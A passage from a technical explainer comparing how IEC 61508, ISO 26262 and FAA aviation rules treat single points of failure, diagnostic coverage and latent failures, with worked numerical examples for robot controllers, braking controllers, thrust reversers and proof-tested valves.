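The controller stops the robot as soon as it detects a dangerous failure, so only undetected dangerous failures count towards the hourly target. Their rate is 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which lies in the SIL 3 band. However, the controller is type B and has no hardware fault tolerance, so its safe failure fraction of 92% allows only SIL 2, and the lower result applies.

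Adding a second identical controller that can also stop the robot on its own raises the fault tolerance to 1. The safe failure fraction stays at 92%, which now allows a SIL 3 claim for the pair. The failure rate also falls, but by less than it would if the controllers failed independently, because some failures affect both at once. In an Analog Devices example where 2% of the dangerous undetected failures are shared, these account for most of the combined failure rate once each channel's rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour or lower, as it is here.

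The manufacturer could instead keep one controller and improve its self-tests. To reach a safe failure fraction of 99%, the tests would have to catch 490 of the 500 dangerous failures, up from 420. The controller would then qualify for SIL 3 even though it would still be a single point of failure. Whether this costs less than adding a second controller depends on how hard the additional 70 failures are to detect.

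Neither change necessarily lifts the whole safety function to SIL 3. The gate switch and the contactor that cuts the motor's power need their own assessments, and the weakest part of the chain sets the limit. If a single contactor qualifies only for SIL 2, the function stays at SIL 2 however many controllers are in front of it. Lundteigen's compendium has a case where the sensor is the weak part. A pressure protection function needs SIL 2 and has one of each element:

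| Element | Type | Safe failure fraction | Limit when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | B | 85% | SIL 1 |
| Controller | B | 95% | SIL 2 |
| Valve | A | 62% | SIL 2 |

The designers have to add a second transmitter, but they can leave the controller and the valve as single points of failure.

### Route 2H: evidence from service

Route 2H does not use the safe failure fraction or the element type. It sets a minimum fault tolerance for each SIL: 0 for SIL 1, 1 for SIL 3 and 2 for SIL 4. For SIL 2, the minimum is 0 in low-demand mode and 1 in high-demand mode. A single pressure transmitter would therefore be enough in Lundteigen's case. The robot's single controller, which qualified for SIL 2 under Route 1H, would not qualify under Route 2H because it operates in high-demand mode.

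In return, manufacturers must supply much better data. Their failure rates must come from similar devices in similar environments and allow for statistical uncertainty, for example by using a rate they are 90% confident is not too low. There is no agreement on how much operating experience is enough. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by exida of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which would take a thousand devices 3.4 years to accumulate. A change to the hardware or software can make the data invalid, so the route suits a valve that stays the same for decades better than a controller that is regularly updated.

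### The dispute over safe failure fraction

A weakness of the safe failure fraction is that a manufacturer can raise it by adding safe failures as well as by reducing dangerous undetected ones. Lundteigen and Rausand pointed out in 2006 that the standard counted any failure as safe if it was not dangerous. A manufacturer could therefore add features with no role in the safety function and count their failures as safe.

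If the manufacturer adds circuits with 7,000 harmless failures per billion hours to the robot's controller, the total failure rate would rise from 1,000 to 8,000 and the safe failure fraction to 7,920 ÷ 8,000 = 99%. The controller would then qualify for SIL 3 without a second channel, even though it would fail eight times as often and its rate of dangerous undetected failures would still be 80 per billion hours.

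Manufacturers have a commercial reason to seek a higher fraction. According to PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), a trade magazine for the refining industry, a SIL 3 function needs three valves in series if their fraction is below 60% but only two at 60% or more. Designers and manufacturers have therefore always tried to prove that their valves reach 60%.

The standard's second edition, published in 2010, answers part of this objection. exida's *Analysis of Architectural Constraints Applied to an ERC Assembly* notes that the two editions use different methods of calculation. Under the current definition, which The Petro Solutions' *Safe Failure Fraction (SFF)* reproduces, a failure is safe only if it triggers the safety function needlessly or makes needless triggering more likely. Lundteigen's compendium accordingly leaves out failures of parts that play no role in the function and failures that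 have no effect on it, so a faulty status lamp no longer improves the score.

A failure that stops the robot for no reason still counts as safe. If the 7,000 extra failures were all of this kind, each robot would have one additional stop about every 16 years, a minor drawback if it avoids the need for a second controller. Lundteigen and Rausand mention that needless stops can also cause wear, create hazards during restart and reduce confidence in alarms. They proposed replacing the fraction with one that credits only detected dangerous failures (λDD divided by the total failure rate). The original controller would score 42% on this measure, and the version with the extra circuits about 5%. The committee would have to set new thresholds for the tables.

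Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF* raises a different problem. A well-made device with 50 dangerous failures per billion hours meets the SIL 3 target without diagnostics, but the architectural limits still require diagnostics or redundancy. A cheap device with 5,000 such failures per billion hours can pass if its self-tests detect 99% of them, which leaves the same 50 undetected.

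The usual defence of the limits, that they protect against optimistic data, is stronger for redundancy than for the safe failure fraction. If a manufacturer underestimates every failure rate by a factor of ten, the fraction doesn't change, because it is a ratio. Still, users of the cheap device would soon notice if its assumed failure rate was wrong, because a hundred devices would report a detected failure about every 12 weeks. Users of the well-made device might learn this only from an accident or a proof test.

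Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, concluded that limits on architecture may be necessary to compensate for systematic failures, but that these limits should not be based on safe failure fraction, which they called "an unnecessary concept". The committee has not followed this advice so far. The draft of the third edition's hardware part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), still has separate tables for type A and type B and an annex on calculating the fraction.

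### Systematic capability

When programmable controllers began to replace relays in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they were suitable for safety functions, partly because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until particular operating conditions triggered it. Suppose the robot controller's program ignores the gate signal for two seconds after a restart. Like the wrong constant in the braking program, this fault does not change λDU, the safe failure fraction or the hardware fault tolerance.

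IEC 61508 therefore grades each element separately for systematic capability, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4 that corresponds to the four SILs. Developers can earn the grade by following the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling design faults (Route 1S) or by showing that the element is proven in use (Route 2S). Route 3S is for assessing existing software.

On Route 1S, the developer works through the standard's tables of techniques. Some techniques are mandatory at every level but must be applied more thoroughly at higher SILs. Project management, for example, needs low effectiveness at SIL 1 and high effectiveness at SIL 4. Developers may omit a "highly recommended" technique only if they explain why. Checking the error-prone parts of a programming language is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4 and has no recommendation at lower levels. Suppliers turn such requirements into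 rules for their customers. ABB's safety controller, for instance, accepts programs written as sequential function charts up to SIL 2 but not at SIL 3.

The 2025 IEC draft acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A developer who has met all the requirements may still claim the target failure rate for the safety function.

Redundancy helps less here than it does with hardware. Two elements of grade SC 2 may count together as SC 3 only if they are sufficiently independent and a systematic fault in one cannot defeat the function by itself. Adding more elements does not raise the grade further. The robot's two identical controllers run the same program, so after a restart both would ignore the gate for the same two seconds. If that program has grade SC 2, the pair is limited to SIL 2, even though its hardware qualifies for SIL 3.

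## ISO 26262: measuring how much single-point risk remains

ISO 26262, like IEC 61508, allows one element to carry a function whose failure could kill. Engineers calculate how much single-point risk remains in the finished hardware and compare it with limits in Part 5, the hardware part of the standard, which depend on the ASIL. The standard has no table that trades redundancy against self-diagnosis. The current edition is ISO (2018). A draft of the next edition went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

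### From hazard to safety goal

Most hazards can arise in many driving situations, so engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability in each one and keep the highest ASIL. They then write a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle such as "the car must not brake hard without reason". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, as do the parts that could violate the goal.

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) followed these steps for the US road-safety regulator. It described 201 driving situations, rated nine hazards and derived eight safety goals. Losing control of the car's speed while braking hard at medium speed in heavy traffic is rated ASIL D, because it could kill (S3), the situation is common (E4) and the driver could do little about it (C3). Losing stability control while swerving and braking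 at high speed could also kill and is just as hard to control, but it is rated only ASIL B because such manoeuvres are uncommon (E2). In aviation, a failure condition that could destroy the aircraft is catastrophic however rarely the situation arises.

Controllability is often the hardest factor to judge. Becker and colleagues rated unintended braking ASIL D, whereas the earlier motorway example was rated ASIL C on the assumption that drivers behind could usually react. For unintended acceleration on a fast, busy road, one analyst chose C2 and another C3, and they never agreed. Choosing C3 instead of C2 here raises the rating from ASIL C to ASIL D, which makes the limit on random failures ten times stricter.

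### Fault classes

Engineers next sort the possible faults of each hardware part by their effect on the safety goal. Take a controller that applies the brakes by switching hydraulic valves through a driver chip, with the goal that the car must not brake hard without reason:

- A **single-point fault** violates the goal by itself, in a part that has no safety mechanism, meaning no built-in check or protection. For example, a resistor drifts, the controller misreads a signal as a request for full braking, and nothing checks the signal.
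- A **residual fault** also violates the goal by itself. The part has a safety mechanism, but the mechanism misses this fault. The driver chip might stick on in a way that its current monitor cannot see.
- A **multiple-point fault** violates the goal only in combination with another independent fault. If the monitor can catch a stuck driver, the car brakes by mistake only when the monitor has failed too. Engineers can usually stop at pairs, which the standard calls dual-point faults.
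- A **safe fault** does not significantly raise the chance of violating the goal. A driver chip that sticks off is safe here, because it cannot apply the brakes.

The same driver stuck off would be dangerous under a second goal, that the car must brake when needed, so engineers repeat the classification for each goal. A residual fault is as much a single point of failure as a single-point fault, since either can cause the harm alone. The only difference is whether the part has a safety mechanism.

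### Two metrics and their targets

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot violate the goal alone. Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes it as the percentage of possible single defects that a circuit tolerates, weighted by their likelihood. The formula is:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − (λSPF + λRF) ÷ λ

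Here λSPF is the total rate of single-point faults, λRF is the total rate of residual faults, and λ is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware. Like IEC 61508's safe failure fraction, the metric is a ratio, so it does not measure how often the hardware fails.

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average probability per operating hour, over the vehicle's life, that random hardware failures violate a safety goal. Kleyner and Knoell (2018), in *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version*, note that reliability engineers had not commonly used such an average. The average differs from a constant failure rate when a design has redundancy, because hidden faults accumulate and make an old car more likely to fail than a new one.

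Engineers usually express both failure rates and the PMHF in FIT, or failures per billion hours.

| Metric | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | No target | At least 90%, recommended | At least 97%, required | At least 99%, required |
| PMHF | No target | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT), recommended | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT), required | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour (10 FIT), required |

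Both clauses apply to "ASIL (B), C, and D". The parentheses are easy to miss, but under ISO (2011) they make the clauses a recommendation for ASIL B rather than a requirement. A third target, the latent-fault metric, covers faults that stay hidden.

Companies have some flexibility in meeting even the required targets. In Part 5, ISO (2018) lets a company take its target values from a similar design that it already trusts. A company may also replace the PMHF with a separate evaluation of each possible cause. If it misses a target, it can still argue that the design achieves the safety goal, and an assessor judges the argument. However, a company cannot relax the hardware targets through ASIL decomposition, which divides a requirement between redundant elements, because the standard's vocabulary (ISO, 2018) excludes random hardware failures from that technique.

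### A braking controller in numbers

Suppose the goal of preventing unintended braking is rated ASIL D and the controller has the following invented failure rates. The third column includes only faults that would apply the brakes if nothing intervened.

| Part | All faults (FIT) | Could violate the goal alone (FIT) | Diagnostic coverage | Remaining (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 40 | 20 | 99% | 0.2 |
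| Microcontroller | 200 | 100 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Power supply chip | 60 | 30 | 99% | 0.3 |
| Communication chip | 48 | 20 | 99% | 0.2 |
| Valve driver | 100 | 50 | 90% | 5.0 |
| Reference resistor | 2 | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| Total | 450 | 220.1 | | 6.8 |

The single-point fault metric is 1 − 6.8 ÷ 450 = 98.5%, which misses the 99% target. The PMHF is about 6.8 FIT, or 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets its target. The miss is due to the valve driver, which accounts for less than a quarter of all faults but nearly three-quarters of the uncovered ones. If a better monitor raised the driver's coverage to 97%, the driver's uncovered faults would fall from 5 FIT to 1.5. The total would then be 3.3 FIT and the metric 99.3%, so the controller would meet both targets.

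This estimate of the PMHF leaves out dual-point faults. Das and Taylor (2016), in *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262*, show how to add them for an electric power steering system. Its motor driver has a dangerous failure rate of 28 FIT, and a current check with 90% coverage leaves 2.8 FIT of residual faults. The other 25.2 FIT matter only if the check has already failed, so the engineer multiplies them by the probability of that failure. Dual-point faults made up only 0.02% of the driver's result. Das and Taylor accept leaving them out early in a project but warn that this makes the estimate slightly optimistic.

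The resistor hardly affects either metric, yet it is the only part in the table with single-point faults in the strict sense. At ASIL C and D, ISO 26262 allows such a fault only with a separate argument that it is improbable. The manufacturer can take dedicated measures, such as choosing a resistor rated far above its load or stress-testing new parts to remove weak ones. Otherwise, at ASIL D, it must use conservative data to show that only a small portion of the part's failure rate is dangerous and that this portion is below about 0.01 FIT. At 0.1 FIT, the resistor needs the dedicated measures. Parts with coverage below 90% need a similar argument, a requirement the original valve driver only just avoids.

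A design can pass either metric and fail the other. If every part of the improved controller failed four times as often, the single-point fault metric would stay at 99.3%, but the PMHF would rise to 13.2 FIT and exceed its target. Like the safe failure fraction, the single-point fault metric can also be raised by adding parts whose faults are harmless. Adding connectors with 300 FIT of such faults to the original controller would raise its metric from 98.5% to 99.1% without making it safer. ISO warns that wires, fuses and connectors can dominate the result this way. It suggests separate targets for different kinds of hardware and tells reviewers to check that unnecessary parts have not inflated the score.

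The controller's allowance is also part of a limit for the whole braking function. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a ready-made control unit that uses 3 of the 10 FIT and leaves 7 for the other hardware. But when several systems could each violate the same goal, ISO 26262 allows a company to give each one the full 10 FIT, as long as the combined target is no more than ten times the original. Ten systems could have a combined limit of 100 FIT for one ASIL D goal.

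The coverage figures depend on how the carmaker uses each chip. Chipmakers usually develop a microcontroller before they know which car it will go into, so they calculate its metrics from assumptions about the surrounding system. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026) quotes engineers at the Chinese chipmaker Novosense, who say the calculated metrics no longer hold if the safety manual assumes an external watchdog (a separate timer circuit that monitors the chip) and the carmaker relies on an internal one instead. If the microcontroller's coverage in the example fell from 99% to 90% for this reason, it would leave 10 FIT, which alone would use up the whole allowance.

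Road tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because they cannot reproduce most faults inside a chip. Three new mandatory Chinese standards for automatic emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving therefore require a review of the functional-safety documents as well as vehicle tests.

### How long a fault may act

A safety mechanism must also act in time. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the hazardous event it would cause if no safety mechanism intervened. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) divides the system's response time into the time to detect the fault and the time to reach a safe state. The sum of the two must be less than the fault-tolerant time interval.

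Suppose the valve driver sticks on and the car decelerates at 8 metres per second squared. After 200 milliseconds it has lost about 6 km/h. If the engineers judge that drivers behind can cope with that but not with more, the fault-tolerant time interval is 200 milliseconds. A monitor that takes 100 milliseconds to detect the fault and another 50 to cut power to the valves is fast enough.

Suppose a programmer saves computing time by running the check only twice a second. The monitor still recognises 97% of the driver's dangerous faults, but it may detect them too late. Under ISO 26262, a fault isn't effectively covered if detection and reaction take longer than the fault-tolerant time interval, so all 50 FIT of the driver's dangerous faults become residual. The single-point fault metric drops to 88.5% and the PMHF rises to 51.8 FIT, more than five times the limit, even though no part has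 become less reliable. For the same reason, a test at start-up is not enough for a fault that could arise during the journey.

Timing is one argument for moving functions from many small controllers into one central computer. When a function is spread over many components, each uses part of the time available for a response. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that a central computer can respond faster but also becomes a single point of failure, which designers have to address, for example with redundant hardware and software.

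### Koopman's objection

In *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), Philip Koopman, an American specialist in the safety of embedded software, argues that a low failure rate cannot excuse a single point of failure. When a product is deployed in large numbers for many hours, any complex component, such as a chip or the software on it, will fail somewhere. He concludes that if a failure is likely to kill someone, designers must remove every single point of failure, however unlikely it is to fail.

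His second step concerns what counts as a single point. A fault containment region is a part of a system that faults cannot spread out of or into. Koopman argues that all the code on one processor belongs to the same region, because a fault in any line can have arbitrary effects elsewhere on the chip. A program that checks another program on the same processor may therefore fail along with it. He cites a Siemens study of electronic throttles in which two redundant signals passed through one shared converter inside the processor, so the second signal gave no protection if the converter failed.

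In the example, Koopman would therefore still call the microcontroller a single point of failure if its self-tests ran on the same chip, even though the ISO calculation gives it 99% coverage and 1 FIT remaining. To satisfy Koopman, the designers would need a second chip, with its own power supply and clock, that could cut power to the valves.

The standard's numbers support his first step. Das and Taylor use 9,500 operating hours as a typical vehicle life, so a million cars would accumulate 9.5 billion hours. At the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, hardware failures would violate the safety goal about 95 times. With the improved controller, at 3.3 FIT, they would do so about 31 times. At the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of events in the earlier fleet of 1,000 aircraft was 0.05, partly because that fleet flew only 50 million hours.

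ISO says that PMHF values serve mainly to compare a new design with existing ones and have no "absolute significance", so they are not accident forecasts. It also considers the failure rates in reference handbooks conservative, so the real number of hardware failures may be lower. But the metrics leave out the software faults that Koopman includes. Das and Taylor also acknowledge that analysts tend to believe events are independent when they are not.

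Koopman is right that a large fleet will experience some of these failures, but a second processor would not prevent all of them either. The dispute is about whether a chip's self-tests can achieve 99% coverage when they share its silicon, power and clock. ISO 26262 requires evidence of independence where a design depends on it, but it accepts a well-supported coverage figure for a single chip. That figure becomes harder to support as chips grow more complex. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* warns that the computers in automated vehicles are so much more powerful than traditional controllers that many of the detailed analyses become very burdensome or even impossible.

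Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) show in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard's first edition highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for software only at ASIL D. Neither metric covers a neural network that misses a pedestrian while its hardware is working correctly. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with such errors.

The three industries give different answers when one element can fail dangerously by itself:

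| Rules | Is the element acceptable? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | No, if its failure would be catastrophic | A low failure rate is no excuse. For less severe conditions, a single failure is acceptable within the probability limit. |
| IEC 61508 | Yes, up to SIL 3 | Under Route 1H, the SIL limit depends on the safe failure fraction and the type of equipment. The function must also meet its failure target. SIL 4 requires redundancy. |
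| ISO 26262 | Yes, at every ASIL | At ASIL C and D, the hardware must meet targets for single-point faults and random failures. Parts with no safety mechanism, or with coverage below 90%, need a separate argument. |

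## Failures that stay hidden until a second one arrives

When no single failure can cause a disaster, a disaster requires a second failure while the first is still present. How long the first failure lasts therefore matters as much as how often it occurs. If a failure sets off a warning, the crew can land and mechanics can repair the part, which leaves a few hours for a second failure. A latent failure gives no warning and can last for months or for the life of the machine.

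Some failures persist even after they are detected. A rudder that jams in flight is obvious at once, but nobody can repair it before landing. The FAA therefore requires that, once a flight control has jammed, the combined probability of further failures that could prevent a safe landing be 1/1000 or less. An airline may also keep flying with a part it knows is inoperative, sometimes under a time limit. Latent failures are harder to manage because nobody knows when they occurred.

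### Rate multiplied by exposure time

In the thrust reverser with two locks, the control unit sends a false deploy command at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the second lock fails to hold at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The reverser deploys in flight if the command comes while this lock is broken. The earlier calculation assumed someone checks the lock before every one-hour flight. Suppose mechanics instead check it only once every 1,000 hours.

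A broken lock has no effect on a normal flight, so it stays broken until the next check. If it fails at a constant rate λ₁, the probability that it is broken t hours after a check is 1 − e^(−λ₁t), which is almost exactly λ₁t when the product is small. Just before the next check, at t = T, the probability is 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 = 10⁻². With λ₂ as the rate of false commands, the risk at that moment is:

λ₁ × T × λ₂ = 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

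This is ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The probability of a broken lock grows steadily from zero, so the average over the whole interval is half as much, but 5 × 10⁻⁹ is still too high. With equally reliable parts and a check before every flight, the figure was 10⁻¹¹, so the difference comes entirely from the interval between checks.

The factor T is the exposure time, which the FAA measures from when an item is known to work until it is next known to work, so engineers do not have to guess when the failure occurred. A designer who needs to cut the risk to a tenth can use a lock that fails a tenth as often, or have someone check the existing lock ten times as often.

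MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk*, by an engineer who helped write ARP4761A, instead counts the flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic. If a hidden failure occurs seven times in the life of a fleet and lasts ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 such flights. If it lasts 10,000 flights each time, the fleet makes 70,000, so the risk is a thousand times higher even though the failure rate is the same.

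### Aviation: eliminate, shorten, then limit

Until 2024, US regulations did not stop a manufacturer from certifying an aeroplane in which a hidden (latent) failure could combine with a second one to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers scheduled inspections for latent failures as industry practice. The FAA concluded that weak design standards for these failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents, and added requirements to section 25.1309. Europe had adopted similar requirements in January 2020.

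Paragraph (b)(4) covers every significant latent failure, meaning one that would cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more specific failures or events. The reverser's broken lock is an example. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures as far as practical. The FAA expects them to use current technology to detect the failure and alert the crew, so that it is no longer latent. A position sensor on the lock and a cockpit warning light could do this.

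If elimination is impractical, the manufacturer must shorten the time the failure can stay hidden. The agency prefers an test at every power-up, or a check by the pilots, to maintenance at long intervals. It accepts the exposure as short enough if the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight, or if its rate multiplied by the exposure time is no more than 1/1000. For the lock, that allows 100 hours between checks. A manufacturer may exceed this limit if meeting it would require complex or invasive work between flights, when mechanics are more likely to make mistakes than in a suitable workshop.

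The FAA first proposed to write the 1/1000 limit into the regulation for every significant latent failure. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even to a failure that could do harm only together with several others. The FAA moved the figure into its guidance. At Garmin's request, it also exempted a latent failure if the system would still meet the requirements for catastrophic and hazardous conditions with that failure already present. The European rule has no such exemption, but the FAA expects the difference to matter little, because assuming that a failure has already happened is cautious.

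Paragraph (b)(5) adds stricter limits for a catastrophic condition that results from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The abbreviation is CSL+1, for "catastrophic single latent failure plus one". The manufacturer must first show that further fault tolerance, such as a monitor or a third lock, is impractical. It must then meet two numerical limits:

- With any one latent failure already present, the active failures that could complete the catastrophe must together be remote, which means on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. An active failure is one that shows itself when it occurs.
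- For each active failure, the latent failures that could combine with it must have a total probability of no more than 1/1000.

The overall limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour still applies. A pair of failures at both new limits would have a joint probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the overall limit. The active failure's rate must therefore stay below about 10⁻⁶ per hour if the latent failure has a probability of 10⁻³, and the latent failure's probability must be at most 10⁻⁴ if the active failure's rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

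These additional limits are useful because the fleet's average risk can be low even when a few flights are much more dangerous than the rest. If a flight leaves with a broken lock, one false command would be catastrophic, so the risk on that flight is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the overall limit. The limit on latent failures restricts how often this happens, and the limit on active failures caps the risk when it does.

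### Why a pair below 10⁻⁹ can still fail

The FAA illustrates the rule with a system that has seven minimal cut sets and an average flight time of 2.5 hours. The published table misprints two failure rates as 1 × 10⁶ instead of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and compares some per-flight probabilities with per-hour limits. The first four cut sets are shown below, with these errors corrected and the probabilities given per hour. Names beginning with A denote active failures, and those beginning with L denote latent ones.

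| Cut set | Active failure, per hour | Latent failure: rate × exposure | Joint probability, per hour | Result under (b)(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001: 10⁻⁷ | L001: 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 h = 4 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: the latent failure is too likely |
| 2 | A002: 2 × 10⁻⁵ | L003: 10⁻⁶ × 10 h = 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: with L003 present, A002 and A004 together are too likely |
| 3 | A004: 10⁻⁵ | L003: 10⁻⁶ × 10 h = 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails for the same reason as cut set 2 |
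| 4 | A004: 10⁻⁵ | L005: 10⁻⁶ × 10 h = 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |

The seven cut sets add up to about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the system as a whole meets the 10⁻⁹ limit. It also has no single point of failure, but three of its pairs still break the rule.

The FAA gives the joint probability of cut set 1 as 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This probability is low only because the active failure is so rare, at one in ten million hours. The latent failure is four times as likely as the rule allows. In a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, about four would have the latent failure just before a check, and each would be one failure away from catastrophe. Checking every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would reduce the latent failure's probability to 1/1000, the most the rule allows.

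Cut sets 2 and 3 have the opposite problem, because L003 is very unlikely to be present but the failures that could follow it are too frequent. A002 might pass on its own, since its hourly rate is twice the limit and the FAA accepts a factor of two as "on the order of" for remote conditions. It fails in the published table because the table compares its probability per flight, 5 × 10⁻⁵, with the hourly limit. However, once L003 has occurred, either A002 or A004 would be catastrophic. Their combined rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which exceeds even the FAA's tolerance, so the table's result is correct despite the mixed units.

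Checking for L003 every two flights instead of every four would not help, because this limit assumes that L003 has already happened. With a check before every flight, paragraph (b)(5) would no longer apply to either pair, because L003 could not stay hidden for more than one flight. The designers could also make the active parts more reliable.

In cut set 4, the only active failure that can follow L005 is A004, whose hourly probability is exactly at the limit. A004 can also combine with L003, but the probabilities of latent failures L003 and L005 add up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, far below 1/1000.

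The latent figures in the table are for the last flight before a check, when the risk is highest. To average a risk over many flights, manufacturers use a separate formula in the circular, which the FAA rewrote in 2024. MathPages argues that the rewritten version no longer gives a coherent calculation. For example, L001's exposure time of 1,000 hours covers 400 flights. For the last flight, the formula takes the probability that L001 has occurred by the end of that flight, 4 × 10⁻³, and divides it by 400 to get 10⁻⁵. This is the chance that L001 arises on any one flight, but the average chance that it is present is about 2 × 10⁻³, 200 times higher. The limits in (b)(5) do not depend on this formula, but MathPages points out that manufacturers still need it for major conditions, many of which are latent.

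The calculated exposure times hold only if airlines carry out the checks. Under paragraph (e), manufacturers must designate the necessary checks as certification maintenance requirements and list them in the limitations section of the aircraft's maintenance instructions. The FAA allows small adjustments to the check intervals and, in exceptional cases, short extensions, because the calculations behind the intervals are uncertain.

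Monitors can fail silently too. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA requires the combination of that failure and the loss of the warning to be extremely improbable. It also treats the loss of the warning alone as a failure condition, normally classed as major.

### Proof tests in industrial plant

IEC 61508 uses periodic proof tests to find hidden failures. Without them, the operators of the chemical reactor might not learn that its feed valve had seized until the pressure rose and the valve stayed open.

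Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between proof tests. The probability that the valve has failed rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next. A demand can come at any time, so engineers use the average:

Average probability of failure on demand, one valve = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Das and Taylor use the same expression for parts that undergo periodic tests, on the assumption that repair is instantaneous. If two valves sit in series and either can stop the flow, the protection fails only when both have failed. With independent failures, the probability of this at time t is (λt)², and the average is:

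Average probability of failure on demand, two valves = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = λ²T²/3

Squaring the average for one valve gives λ²T²/4, which is too low because both valves are most likely to have failed near the end of the interval. Testing the valves alternately, half an interval apart, lowers the result from λ²T²/3 to 5λ²T²/24, a reduction of more than a third, with the same number of tests per valve.

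For a valve with an invented rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, the results are:

| Time between proof tests | One valve | Two valves |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One year | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Six months | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Halving the test interval halves the failure probability of one valve and cuts the pair's to a quarter. The plant in the earlier example needed a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. A single valve would have to be tested every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, to meet this, and the operator might have to interrupt production each time. Two valves would need a test only every 4.4 years, as long as no shared cause disables both.

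The second formula also applies to the reverser's other cut set, in which the hydraulic valve opens without a command while both locks are broken. With a check before every flight, the probability of this combination was 10⁻¹⁵. If mechanics check the locks only every 1,000 hours, the average probability that both are broken is (10⁻²)²/3, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the valve's 10⁻⁵ gives 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300,000 times the original figure, so a combination of three failures can be significant when two of them are hidden.

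### Cars: the latent-fault metric

Car owners do not carry out proof tests on their brake controllers, so the car has to test itself. In ISO 26262, a latent fault is a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not perceive within a specified time. A typical example is a dead monitor. The latent-fault metric is the share of the remaining faults that are not latent:

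Latent-fault metric = 1 − λMPF,L ÷ (λ − λSPF − λRF)

Here λMPF,L is the total rate of latent multiple-point faults, and λ is again the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware. The formula subtracts single-point and residual faults (λSPF and λRF) because the single-point fault metric already covers them. The targets are lower than for that metric:

| | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
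|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-fault metric | No target | At least 60%, recommended | At least 80%, recommended | At least 90%, required |

The improved braking controller had a total failure rate of 450 FIT, of which 3.3 FIT could cause unintended braking without a second fault. That leaves 446.7 FIT. Suppose 60 FIT of this remainder comes from faults that disable the monitors or the switch that cuts power to the valves. The brakes work normally without these parts, so the driver notices nothing. If the car never tests these parts, the metric is 1 − 60 ÷ 446.7 = 86.6%, which meets the target for ASIL C but not for ASIL D. A start-up test that finds 80% of these faults would leave 12 FIT latent and raise the metric to 97.3%.

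The missing test would barely change the PMHF, the other metric for random failures. Over a vehicle life of 9,500 hours, the probability that the protection has failed reaches 60 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500 = 5.7 × 10⁻⁴. Even if every such failure removed the protection against all 216.8 FIT of covered faults, the added failure rate would be only about 0.12 FIT at the end of the car's life, against a limit of 10 FIT. Yet in a fleet of a million cars, about 570 would reach that age without working protection. The latent-fault metric gives designers a reason to test their monitors even when the calculated risk alone does not.

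The metric has no term for exposure time. A test either finds a fault soon enough for the fault not to count as latent, or it doesn't. Exposure time enters through the PMHF, as the steering example in Das and Taylor shows. The current check on the motor driver works by opening a relay that cuts the power. The relay can fail too, so the car tests it at every start, which they assume happens once an hour. If Y is the share of relay faults that this test can find, the probability that the relay has failed by the end of the car's life is:

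λ × 9,500 × (1 − Y) + λ × 1 × Y

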